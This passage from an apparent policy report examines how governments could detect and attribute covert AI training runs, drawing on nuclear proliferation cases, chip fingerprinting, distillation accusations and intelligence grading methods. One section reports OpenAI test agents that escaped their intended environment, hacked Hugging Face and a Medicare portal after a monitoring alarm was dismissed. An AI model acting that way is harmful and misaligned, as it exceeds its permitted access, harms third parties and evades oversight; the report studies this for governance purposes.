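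The reply's author guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI, improvements in algorithms would slow to about a third of their present rate. Two large governments could manage to watch 500 known people. They would learn a good deal about whether somebody was assembling a team for new research, but little about a team repeating known methods. The author also warns that this approach would become less effective once AI could do the research.

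Its last argument is about deterrence. The author expects that leaders who believed superintelligent AI could kill everyone would threaten almost anything to stop it, including the destruction of data centres. They could threaten a data centre knowing only its location, but they would need a name to threaten whoever ordered the run with punishment. A controller who expects to remain anonymous has less reason to fear that punishment.

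Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, is much less confident about what rivals can observe. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) examines a proposal that states should deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, which requires each to know how far the other has got. He argues that counts of chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, that a breakthrough may come faster than analysts can interpret it, and that the work will be spread over many laboratories. Espionage may also increase the tension it is meant to relieve, since an agent who monitors a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

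His main example is DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it had needed far less computing power than they expected. DeepSeek had published the model, so everyone knew who had made it. The example therefore supports his claim about measuring progress, but it doesn't show that a large run's operator would stay unknown.

Much of the disagreement arises because MIRI asks whether a government could find most of the chips, while Arnold asks whether it could tell what a rival had achieved with them. A rule based on FLOP avoids some of the difficulty Arnold describes, because a monitor can establish a violation without knowing how capable the model is. His points about speed and scattered work still apply, as does his warning about false alarms. He imagines the United States noticing that China is stockpiling chips for a national cloud service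 and mistaking this for a dash to superintelligence.

Koopmanschap and Barten recommend whistleblower programmes for finding deliberately hidden sites, but say public information gives little idea of what intelligence agencies could achieve by combining their methods. Nuclear history offers some evidence of what they could achieve.

### Secret nuclear programmes

Iran started secret work on uranium enrichment in 1985. In August 2002, an exiled opposition group publicly identified a site at Natanz, where construction had begun around 2001. The IAEA visited in February 2003 and reported in November that the enrichment programme had existed for 18 years. Foreign intelligence agencies had known something before August 2002, so detection came earlier than public disclosure.

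Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert in about 2001. From above, it looked like an ordinary square building. In spring 2007, Israel gave the United States photographs from inside the building that showed parts of a reactor. Israel bombed the site that September. In April 2008, American officials publicly described the site and North Korea's part in it. The IAEA took until 2011 to conclude that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

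| Case | Work began | Outsiders identified it | Public accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, enrichment | 1985 | Before August 2002, exact date not public | August 2002 |
| Syria, reactor | About 2001 | Spring 2007 | April 2008 |
| Iraq, alleged revival | It did not happen | Mistaken assessment, October 2002 | From August 2002 |

In the Syrian case, identification took about six years, roughly 24 times the length of a 90-day run. Part of that gap reflects how slowly states build reactors, and a fair comparison would measure an AI project from when it began to acquire chips. Even so, neither case suggests that agencies reliably uncover a hidden project within weeks. The record also omits any programme that nobody has discovered, so it may understate how long secrecy lasts.

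There are too few cases for useful statistics. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) calculates a rate of 0.11 discoveries a year from 1991 to 2024, or about four in 34 years. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.3 a year. The calculated rate also doesn't show how long each programme had stayed hidden.

Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only chips and data centres leave a notable physical trace and research needs relatively few of them. Attribution may be harder too. A secret reactor almost always belongs to the state on whose land it stands, so finding it usually identifies who controls it. But a data hall may serve a foreign tenant acting for someone in a third country. The closest parallel among these cases is North Korea's role in Syria's reactor, which the building's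 location could not reveal.

Iraq shows the opposite error. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had been much larger than foreign agencies had thought. That failure made later analysts more inclined to assume the worst. In October 2002, an American intelligence assessment judged that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, although the State Department's intelligence office disagreed. The judgement rested partly on a purchase of aluminium tubes, which most of the agencies thought were for enriching uranium but which Iraq was using for rockets.

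IAEA inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003, the agency's head told the UN Security Council that the agency had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in three months of inspections. The invasion began 13 days later. In September 2004, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards reported that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and that the team had found no concerted effort to restart it.

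An insider had also misled the agencies about biological weapons. An Iraqi engineer in Germany, codenamed Curveball, described mobile laboratories for making them, and the US Secretary of State repeated the claim to the Security Council in February 2003. The engineer admitted in 2011 that he had lied. American analysts had relied on reports from German intelligence, and the CIA did not question him itself until 2004, a year after the invasion.

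## How real cases were attributed and how long it took

No government appears to have publicly attributed an unregistered training run to its operator under a registration rule, and few such rules exist. The closest cases involve companies accused of training on forbidden chips, companies accused of copying a rival's model, and AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers. In each case, someone had to trace the activity to a company, and most accounts give enough dates to estimate how long that took.

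### DeepSeek's chips

On 23 February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from export to China. According to the Reuters report, carried in The Straits Times as *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, the official stated the type of chip as a fact but said only that the chips were "likely" in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia. Reuters wrote that this "could" be a violation of export controls.

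The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, so outsiders could not check the claim. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to American export controls in general, and a foreign ministry spokesperson said she was not aware of the circumstances, according to Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

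The accusation had already been public for some weeks. The Insider's *Китайский стартап DeepSeek обучил новую ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, cites press accounts from December 2025 that smugglers had taken servers apart before delivering them and that DeepSeek was probably using the chips. The official may have had separate intelligence or been repeating what the same sources had told journalists, so the statement can't count as independent confirmation.

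Public technical evidence from the finished models followed in November. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Will DePue examined the published parameters of models from several Chinese developers. A model's parameters start as random numbers, which depend partly on how many processor cores are in the chip that generates them. Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips have 148 cores, while the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Training changes the parameters but leaves traces of their starting values. DePue recovered these traces and searched for the combination of chip and starting settings that would reproduce them.

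The two DeepSeek V4 models, released in April 2026, matched Blackwell chips. So did four newer models from the Chinese developers Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Earlier models from all four companies matched Hopper, Nvidia's previous generation, as did the newest readable models from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and others.

A search this large will produce some matches by luck. The study tried about 6 trillion combinations, and the best chance match was expected to be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The strongest evidence for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it, so luck is not a plausible explanation. A flaw in the method would be a more serious worry. The method was tested on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and its results matched the disclosures every time. That is reassuring, although 24 correct answers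 out of 24 is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%.

The fingerprint shows which type of chip created the starting values. It doesn't prove that the same type did the training, though it would be odd to start a model on one cluster and train it on a different one. Specially configured AMD chips could leave the same trace, and the study ruled them out for only one of the six models. The study also says that its findings don't establish where the chips were, how the companies gained access to them or whether anyone broke export rules. The November evidence supports the official's claim about the type of chip but adds nothing about Inner Mongolia.

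These runs were large enough to fall under a strict treaty. The study's best estimate is that the larger V4 model was trained on 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months. Even 2,000 of the slower H100s, running for two months at the study's assumed 35% utilisation, would perform about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than three times the threshold of the ban that Scher and colleagues propose.

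Attribution starts with an unknown operator, however, whereas here, as with DeepSeek-R1, everyone knew whose model it was and the open question was which hardware DeepSeek had used. Investigators could not identify the operator of an anonymous model from the fingerprint. Once they had a copy of the parameters, it could help them rule out suspects who have no access to that type of chip.

### Chips in a third country

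Unemployment Labs also cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwells were being installed in Malaysia for the Chinese company ByteDance, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. The newspaper therefore named the user before all the chips were running, which is when a monitor would want to know. This suggests that putting chips abroad is not enough to keep a large user anonymous.

The comparison with a covert project is weak for two reasons. American rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, so if ByteDance is renting these, it has less reason to hide the arrangement. The project is also very large, and a purchase of that size involves many suppliers, contractors and probably lenders, any of whom might talk to a journalist. The study estimates cluster sizes for five of the Blackwell models, and the largest of its best estimates is 3,000 chips, a twelfth of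 the number in Malaysia. Naming ByteDance doesn't identify the owner of the chips or the operator of the building, and a government that wanted to switch the chips off would need those names too.

### Companies accused of copying a model

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models, but the leading American companies forbid competitors to distill theirs. Anyone who collects millions of answers from a rival's model is probably preparing or carrying out a training run, so the rival's records may identify the run's operator.

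On the same day as the DeepSeek chip report, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes to them more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic claimed "high confidence" in each attribution but gave no probabilities. The grounds it gave overall were IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, other companies' reports of the same behaviour.

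The specific grounds differed by company:

| Accused company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised accounts with shared payment methods; request data traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data and infrastructure; timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

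Links to named employees are much stronger evidence than a match in timing, because many companies release products in the same months. Shared payment methods show that accounts are connected but not who controls them. Anthropic did not publish its data, so outsiders have to take its description on trust. It also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with the accused companies and used the same statement to argue for export controls. None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

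The MiniMax case is the closest example of attributing a training run in progress. Anthropic says it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic could see this without knowing where MiniMax's chips were or how many it had.

Anthropic's next major accusation has clearer dates. In a letter of 10 June 2026, Anthropic told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*. Anthropic thus named Alibaba 49 days after the first of these exchanges and five days after the last. Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* reports that Alibaba had no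 comment.

The campaign clearly continued after the letter of accusation. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, though some of the increase may come from older traffic that was only later matched to the company. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

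### What the account records concealed

The September report names seven Chinese developers, again with "high confidence". Several of its cases show how investigators could blame the wrong party if they relied on accounts alone. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because resellers serve several customers through the same accounts. An investigator who attributed the whole pool to Alibaba would have blamed it for its competitors' requests.

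According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. One request relayed by DeepSeek came from someone working with data from a Russian agency associated with the defence ministry. The technical evidence was a better guide to the operator than the request's text, which alone would have suggested that a Russian official was using Claude. That person apparently thought they were using DeepSeek.

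According to Anthropic, MiniMax had gone further by setting up a reseller through a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax. The reseller offered Anthropic and OpenAI models but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic took this as a sign that the business existed to collect training data. The product range fits that explanation but would not be enough to show that the reseller was linked to MiniMax, and a reseller might also offer only foreign models because its customers can easily buy Chinese ones elsewhere.

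SenseTime, another company on the list, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges from data vendors. A developer that only did this would leave no accounts for Anthropic to trace. But SenseTime also used Claude to launch and monitor training runs, so Anthropic had records of both the training and the data collection. An operator that relies on an outside AI system for engineering help lets the system's supplier see details of the project that satellites can't show.

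### How far others confirmed the accusations

Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate in April, noted that OpenAI and Google, like Anthropic, had reported distillation by Chinese firms on their services. The three companies have separate logs, so their reports partly corroborate one another. The corroboration is weaker than three independent investigations would provide, because the companies share information about these campaigns and have a common commercial interest in stopping them.

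The White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns in a memo on 23 April. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. The advisory listed the American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

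Five of the six names also appear in Anthropic's September report, which covers Z.ai under its Chinese name, Zhipu. The agencies added StepFun and left out Xiaomi and SenseTime. The difference suggests that they had some evidence from elsewhere, perhaps from another American company, but it does not show that they checked Anthropic's attributions independently. If they relied on Anthropic's logs for the five shared names, their agreement adds little support for those attributions.

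The accusers disagree more about who directed the work than about which companies did it. According to Kundu, Anthropic alleged in its June letter that the Chinese government was complicit in Alibaba's campaign. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that three American agencies said only that the government was "likely" aware of the activity. After nearly two years of alleged activity, the agencies named the companies but did not claim, at least in that passage, that the state had directed them.

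### AI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing the hacking skills of several models and had not meant them to reach the internet. The case has an unusually full timeline, and OpenAI eventually admitted responsibility, though the case did not involve a training run.

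The first warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool at OpenAI reported suspicious activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided the test did not need to stop. Hugging Face dates the first recovered action of the attack to 9 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that the agents entered Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July and that the company cut off their access on 13 July.

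Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. It had detected the activity, stopped it and studied it for several days. It could tell that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not whose it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI made the connection almost by accident, according to the timeline in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 16 July, it asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Three days later, while investigating a break-in on its own network, OpenAI began cancelling stolen credentials. Some gave access to Hugging Face, so on 20 July OpenAI asked for help cancelling them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies had been investigating the same incident.

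Those credentials were good evidence because very few people could have had them. A similar attack style or a burst of activity at the same hour would have fitted many suspects. The match took one conversation, and most of the delay occurred because neither company knew to compare its records with the other's.

OpenAI identified the agents as its own four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure, nine days after they entered Hugging Face's main systems, 11 days after their first recovered action, and 23 days after OpenAI's own monitoring tool raised an alarm. The agents had lost their access to Hugging Face a week before anyone knew whose they were, so containment did not depend on attribution in this case.

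OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, it hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining how the agents had behaved. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

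Their investigation covered only events between 7 and 13 July, the period OpenAI asked them to examine, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It left out the missed warning in June and the days in which OpenAI traced the attack to itself. Explaining why the agents carried out the attack took far longer than identifying their operator. METR says a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

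### A slower case at the same company

An OpenAI agent reportedly entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI reportedly learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the entry. If those dates are right, the company took between six and eleven weeks to learn of the entry, and another ten days to six weeks to tell the government.

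The same company was responsible in both cases and presumably held records of its agents' activity in both. Such records give a quick answer only if somebody has a reason to search them. Hugging Face noticed the intruders within days and announced the attack publicly. If nobody affected reports the activity, evidence that would identify the operator in an afternoon can go unread for weeks.

### The lags compared

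Each time in the table runs from the earliest dated event in the case to when somebody named the company responsible or, for the Medicare portal, to when the government learned of it. The table omits Anthropic's February accusations and the chips in Malaysia because the accounts give no starting date.

| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | First recovered action, 9 July 2026 | OpenAI recognises its agents, 20 July | 11 days |
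| Alibaba's copying | First exchange counted, 22 April 2026 | Anthropic's letter, 10 June | 49 days |
| DeepSeek's chips, official's claim | Press reports, December 2025 | Official's statement, 23 February 2026 | 8 to 12 weeks |
| OpenAI's agent at Medicare | Entry, reportedly 18 June 2026 | Government told, reportedly 10 September | 84 days |
| Xiaomi's copying | First period counted, March 2026 | Anthropic's report, September | About 6 months |
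| DeepSeek's chips, technical evidence | Release of V4, April 2026 | Published study, 12 November | About 7 months |
| Six developers' copying, US agencies | Late 2024 | Joint advisory, September 2026 | Nearly 2 years |

Several of these figures measure the time until someone publicly named the operator, which may be later than when they identified it. Anthropic says it disrupted the campaigns in its September report as it found them, so it probably identified Xiaomi well before publishing the name. The American agencies may also have known the six companies for a long time. A government can act on a private finding, so the long lags in the table are less discouraging than they look. The DeepSeek rows, however, understate the lag because they count from when the accusation or the model became public. The accounts don't say when DeepSeek began training, but the lag from that date must be longer.

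Attribution was faster when someone had detailed records, a reason to search them and a distinctive item to search for. Hugging Face and OpenAI held the same credentials. Anthropic could compare the requests on its own service with the public profiles of a company's staff without needing anyone's permission. The study of DeepSeek's chips was not possible until DeepSeek published its parameters and someone invented a way to read them. Now that the method exists, the next comparison should be much quicker.

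The operator's cooperation mattered as much as technique. OpenAI investigated itself and publicly confirmed the result the next day, which settled who was responsible. DeepSeek has had no incentive to do the same. A correct accusation against a silent company can still be disputed for months, and this is more likely when a government withholds its sources.

### Why covert runs may be harder

These lags don't reliably indicate how long it would take to attribute a hidden training run. Every organisation in the table was already well known, and the Chinese developers released their models under their own names. Investigators were choosing among a few dozen plausible companies. A covert run might belong to a firm that nobody has heard of, with no staff profiles or product plans for investigators to compare.

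Most of the cases also left traces on another organization's computers. Copying Claude requires millions of requests to Anthropic, and breaking into Hugging Face leaves records at Hugging Face. An operator that trains on its own chips with data it already has need not contact any outside service. In that case, no victim would notice the run, and investigators would have no second set of logs to compare.

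The table also includes only solved cases. Suppose investigators identify the operators of three covert runs out of ten, after 20, 40 and 60 days, and never identify the other seven. A table of solved cases would show an average of 40 days and omit the seven failures. Public records don't show how many such failures there have been.

A monitor would have an advantage over the accusers in the table, none of whom had a treaty right to enter a suspect building, question its staff or demand its customer records. OpenAI let outside researchers in by choice, and limited what they examined. A government with the legal power to compel such access might have named some of these operators sooner, provided it knew which site or company to investigate.

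## Grading confidence and naming a provisional operator

The accusers in these cases described their certainty in ways that are hard to compare. The official who discussed DeepSeek's chips said how likely their location was but not how good the evidence was, and Anthropic did the reverse. A government that has to act on a name needs both, but governments seldom publish both themselves. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a German think tank's study of how states blame others for hacking, found a stated level of confidence or likelihood in only a few instances. Intelligence agencies set stricter rules for their own analysts.

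### Likelihood and confidence

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, ties seven expressions of likelihood to ranges of probability in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). It approved the standards again in June 2023. British analysts use a similar "probability yardstick", which appears in the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

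| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
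| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The scales differ most in the middle. If there is a 42% chance that a company is behind a run, an American analyst should call this "unlikely" and a British analyst should call it a "realistic possibility". A reader might look elsewhere after seeing the first phrase but take the company seriously after seeing the second. An international monitor would have to choose one scale and print the percentages next to the words.

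Both systems separate confidence from likelihood. Likelihood is the probability that a statement is true, while confidence grades the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind that probability. British analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. The security company Sophos adapted an ODNI scale for its *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, which reserves "high confidence" for sound arguments that draw on consistent, high-quality reports from several sources and leave few gaps.

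Suppose two teams each estimate a 70% chance that the main tenant of a data hall is training an unregistered model. The first team has one anonymous tip and a general belief that main tenants use most of their space. The second has read months of access logs, questioned the staff and compared the tenant's contracts with its electricity use. A call to the landlord could move the first team's estimate to 10% or 95%, but would hardly change the second team's. Both teams should call the tenant the "likely" user, the first with low confidence and the second with high confidence.

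"Likely, with low confidence" therefore means that the tenant is the leading candidate so far, but a little more work could easily change the answer. A government that receives this finding should make the telephone call before doing anything that would hurt the tenant.

ODNI forbids analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. The first team would have to write something like "The main tenant is likely the user. Our confidence in this judgment is low because it depends on one anonymous tip." The extra sentence also gives the team room to explain what is missing.

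Confidence levels have critics within the agencies. A National Intelligence University paper, which ODNI released in 2024, called for "refining or replacing" them. A monitor could rely less on these levels by always giving the reason for the one it assigns, as the British rules require.

### Grading each report

A third system grades individual reports before anyone draws a conclusion from them. NATO forces use a version of it, often called the Admiralty code. Each report gets a letter grade for its source and a number grade for what the source reported.

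| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

Each report needs one grade for its source and another for its information, because good sources sometimes pass on bad information. If a customs officer with a good record repeats a rumour that conflicts with the shipping documents, the report might get a B4. If an unknown caller gives serial numbers that match the chipmaker's sales records, the report might get an F1. An investigator who graded only the sources would rank the rumour above the serial numbers, even though the records support the serial numbers and contradict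 the rumour.

The top credibility grade can mislead. Three agencies may each hold a report that the other two seem to confirm, even though all three reports came from the same engineer. Analysts should trace each report back to the original person or record before calling it confirmed. ODNI's list of things to check about a source is also useful. It includes the source's access, motives and expertise, the age of the information, and the possibility of deliberate deception.

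### What investigators of cyberattacks have learned

Cyberattack investigators also begin with an anonymous event and work back to whoever was responsible. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides this work into three levels. On the technical level, investigators establish how the intruder got in and what the software did. On the operational level, they develop competing explanations of what the operation was and who could have prepared it. On the strategic level, they decide who was responsible and why.

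Rid and Buchanan observe that uncertainty tends to grow from the technical level to the strategic one. An investigator may be able to determine from a log file how an intruder entered a network, but rarely why. Uncertainty probably grows the same way for training runs, where the controller is usually the hardest layer to establish.

In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin (2016) distinguishes between attributing an incident to a machine, to the person who used it, and to the party ultimately responsible. Lin adds that naming the responsible party raises legal and political questions as well as factual ones. These three levels roughly match the layers of a training run's operator. Identifying the machine leads to the facility operator and chip owner, the person who used it corresponds to the user, and the responsible party corresponds to the controller.

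According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, American investigators first examine the attacker's techniques and malware, then the infrastructure behind the attack, and combine these with analysis of the attacker's intent. ODNI's 2018 guide to cyber attribution lists much the same indicators. The table compares the main clues in a cyberattack with those in a training run. The last column is based on judgement because nobody has tested these methods on unregistered runs.

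| Clue in a cyberattack | Counterpart in a training run | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and domain names from earlier attacks | Accounts, leases, suppliers and engineers from earlier projects | High |
| The preparation the attack required | Chips, electricity and skilled staff | High for the largest runs, low for small ones |
| Mistakes, such as a reused email address | The same | High, but unpredictable |
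| Software shared with earlier attacks | Training code and saved copies of the model | High only if the files are private and investigators can get them |
| Working hours and language | Times when staff restart failed jobs; comments in the code | Low |
| Choice of victim | None | None |

The preparation an operation requires can greatly narrow the list of suspects. Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, used detailed knowledge of those machines, and its makers would have needed similar centrifuges for testing. Rid and Buchanan conclude that few governments could have managed this. The number of possible operators of a training run likewise falls as the run gets larger, from a great many at 260 chips to a few at 100,000.

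Working hours are weaker evidence than they look. When the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, it noted that their servers went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Investigators use such patterns widely, but Rid and Buchanan warn that they are easy to fake. A training run also continues day and night, so only the times when people intervene could reveal their time zone.

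*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) adapts cyber-intelligence methods to the search for AI systems that have escaped human control. It rates round-the-clock activity as a low-value clue because it is easy to mimic, and procurement records and budgets as easy to obtain but of medium value. Those ratings are for a different problem, and the team had no confirmed incidents to test them on, but the preference for records over timing seems right for training runs too.

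A training run has no victim whose identity might suggest a motive, but its location helps identify the operator much more than the location of a hacker's rented server does, because large numbers of chips are difficult to move. Buildings have provided evidence even in a cyber case. When intruders stole data from American defence networks in the late 1990s, investigators checked old aerial images of suspected buildings for new communications equipment. They combined the images with intercepted communications and human sources, and attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with what Rid and Buchanan call reasonable certainty.

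Individual people can connect a technical trace to an organisation. In 2014, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike linked a hacker's online name to a man whose photo albums showed the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese military unit. Investigators of a training run would often go the other way, from a known building to an engineer who works there and to the engineer's employer. Rid and Buchanan caution that one such link may not be enough. An engineer may also have a second job.

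### Combining the evidence

Investigators can use Bayes' rule to combine several pieces of evidence. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, they have three candidates for the user of a data hall: the facility owner, the main tenant and an unknown subtenant. From experience with similar halls, they start with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%.

They then find purchase records for networking equipment of the kind a large training run needs, delivered to the main tenant. They judge that such records are four times as likely to exist if the tenant is the user as they would be if the owner were, and twice as likely if the subtenant is. The ratio is therefore 1:4:2. They multiply each starting probability by its part of the ratio:

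30 × 1 = 30, 50 × 4 = 200, 20 × 2 = 40.

The total is 270, so the tenant's new probability is 200 ÷ 270, or 74%. Next, a supplier's employee tells them that the tenant's engineers have been planning a large run. They judge that the employee's report favours the three candidates 1:3:1. Multiplying again gives 30, 600 and 40, so the tenant's probability rises to 600 ÷ 670, or 90%.

| | Facility owner | Main tenant | Unknown subtenant |
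|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| After the purchase records | 11% | 74% | 15% |
| After the employee's report, if independent | 4% | 90% | 6% |

On the American scale, the tenant has gone from a "likely" operator to a "very likely" one. But the second step is valid only if the employee learned of the plan independently of the purchase records. If the employee inferred the plan from those records, the report adds no new evidence and the probability stays at 74%.

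Investigators often will not know whether the employee was repeating the records. Suppose there is a 50% chance of that, and that an independent employee would make this report 60% of the time if the tenant were the user and 20% of the time otherwise. The probability of hearing the report is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80% if the tenant is the user, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% if not. The ratio shrinks from 1:3:1 to 3:4:3, and the probability that the tenant is the user reaches only 79%. Finding out where the employee got the information could help more than finding a third report.

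It helps to collect different kinds of evidence, because they are less likely to be wrong for the same reason. A faulty power meter and a dishonest witness, for example, are unlikely to have a common cause. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify an AI agreement that they consider largely independent. Three are technical (security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters), and the others are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. But an interview and a whistleblower's report can repeat the same office rumour, so investigators have to check whether each item of evidence is independent of the others.

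### A procedure for provisional identification

A provisional identification names an operator and may justify limited, reversible action while the inquiry continues. No government appears to have published a procedure for provisionally identifying the operator of a training run. The steps below, which nobody has tried, combine the intelligence standards with the cyber methods.

1. List the rival explanations. The list should include an innocent one, such as a declared run or a job that only resembles training, and "somebody else". Otherwise the arithmetic will divide all the probability among the named suspects even if none of them is responsible.
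2. Grade every piece of evidence and trace it to its origin. Items with the same origin count once.
3. Grade each layer of operator separately. Give a likelihood and a confidence level for the facility operator, chip owner, user and controller, and leave a layer blank if there is no good candidate.
4. State what would overturn each judgment, and look for it.
5. Set a time for review, after which the identification lapses unless somebody renews it. A change of tenant or owner should trigger an earlier review.
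6. Record dissent, with reasons, in the same document that names the operator.

The first step guards against a bias that Rid and Buchanan illustrate with a hypothetical case, in which Saudi investigators find that Shia activists in their own country carried out a cyberattack and assume that Iran gave the orders, though the evidence does not show it. A government that already suspects a rival of secret AI work could likewise assume that a foreign-owned data hall is working for a foreign ministry. Under the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, analysts should distinguish judgements that rely on information from those that rely only on assumptions. The sentence that makes this distinction for the controller layer will often be the most useful one in an attribution assessment.

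ODNI's standards call for analysts to assess alternative explanations, identify signs that would change a judgment, explain any change from earlier findings and tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. Leaders may not heed recorded dissent, as happened with the State Department's disagreement in the 2002 American assessment of Iraq's nuclear programme. Rid and Buchanan suggest that a separate team should repeat the whole analysis when the stakes are high enough.

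For the invented data hall, with doubt about the employee's source, a finding might look like this:

| Layer | Name | Likelihood | Confidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility operator | Owner of the hall | Almost certain | High | A contract under which another firm runs the hall |
| Chip owner | Main tenant | Very likely | Moderate | A lease showing that the tenant rents the chips |
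| User | Main tenant | Likely | Low | A subtenant's account or payments |
| Controller | No name | – | – | – |

An official can see from this table that the next request should go to the tenant, for its customer records. An action requires a higher probability when a mistake would do more harm, so the same finding may justify a request for records but not a penalty.

A monitor does not have to name the operator publicly. In *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (2017), the US Intelligence Community explained that it can rarely reveal the full basis of its judgments without exposing sources and methods. Publicity also changes the suspect's behaviour. In 2014, hackers dismantled one of their operations within an hour after the security company Kaspersky published a report on it. Publicity might stop a training run too, which a monitor might welcome,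 but an operator with a saved copy of the model could continue somewhere else. But Rid and Buchanan argue that publishing details makes an attribution more credible and lets outsiders improve it. A monitor could start with a confidential finding and publish the evidence later, when it no longer needs to surprise the operator.

### Three hard cases

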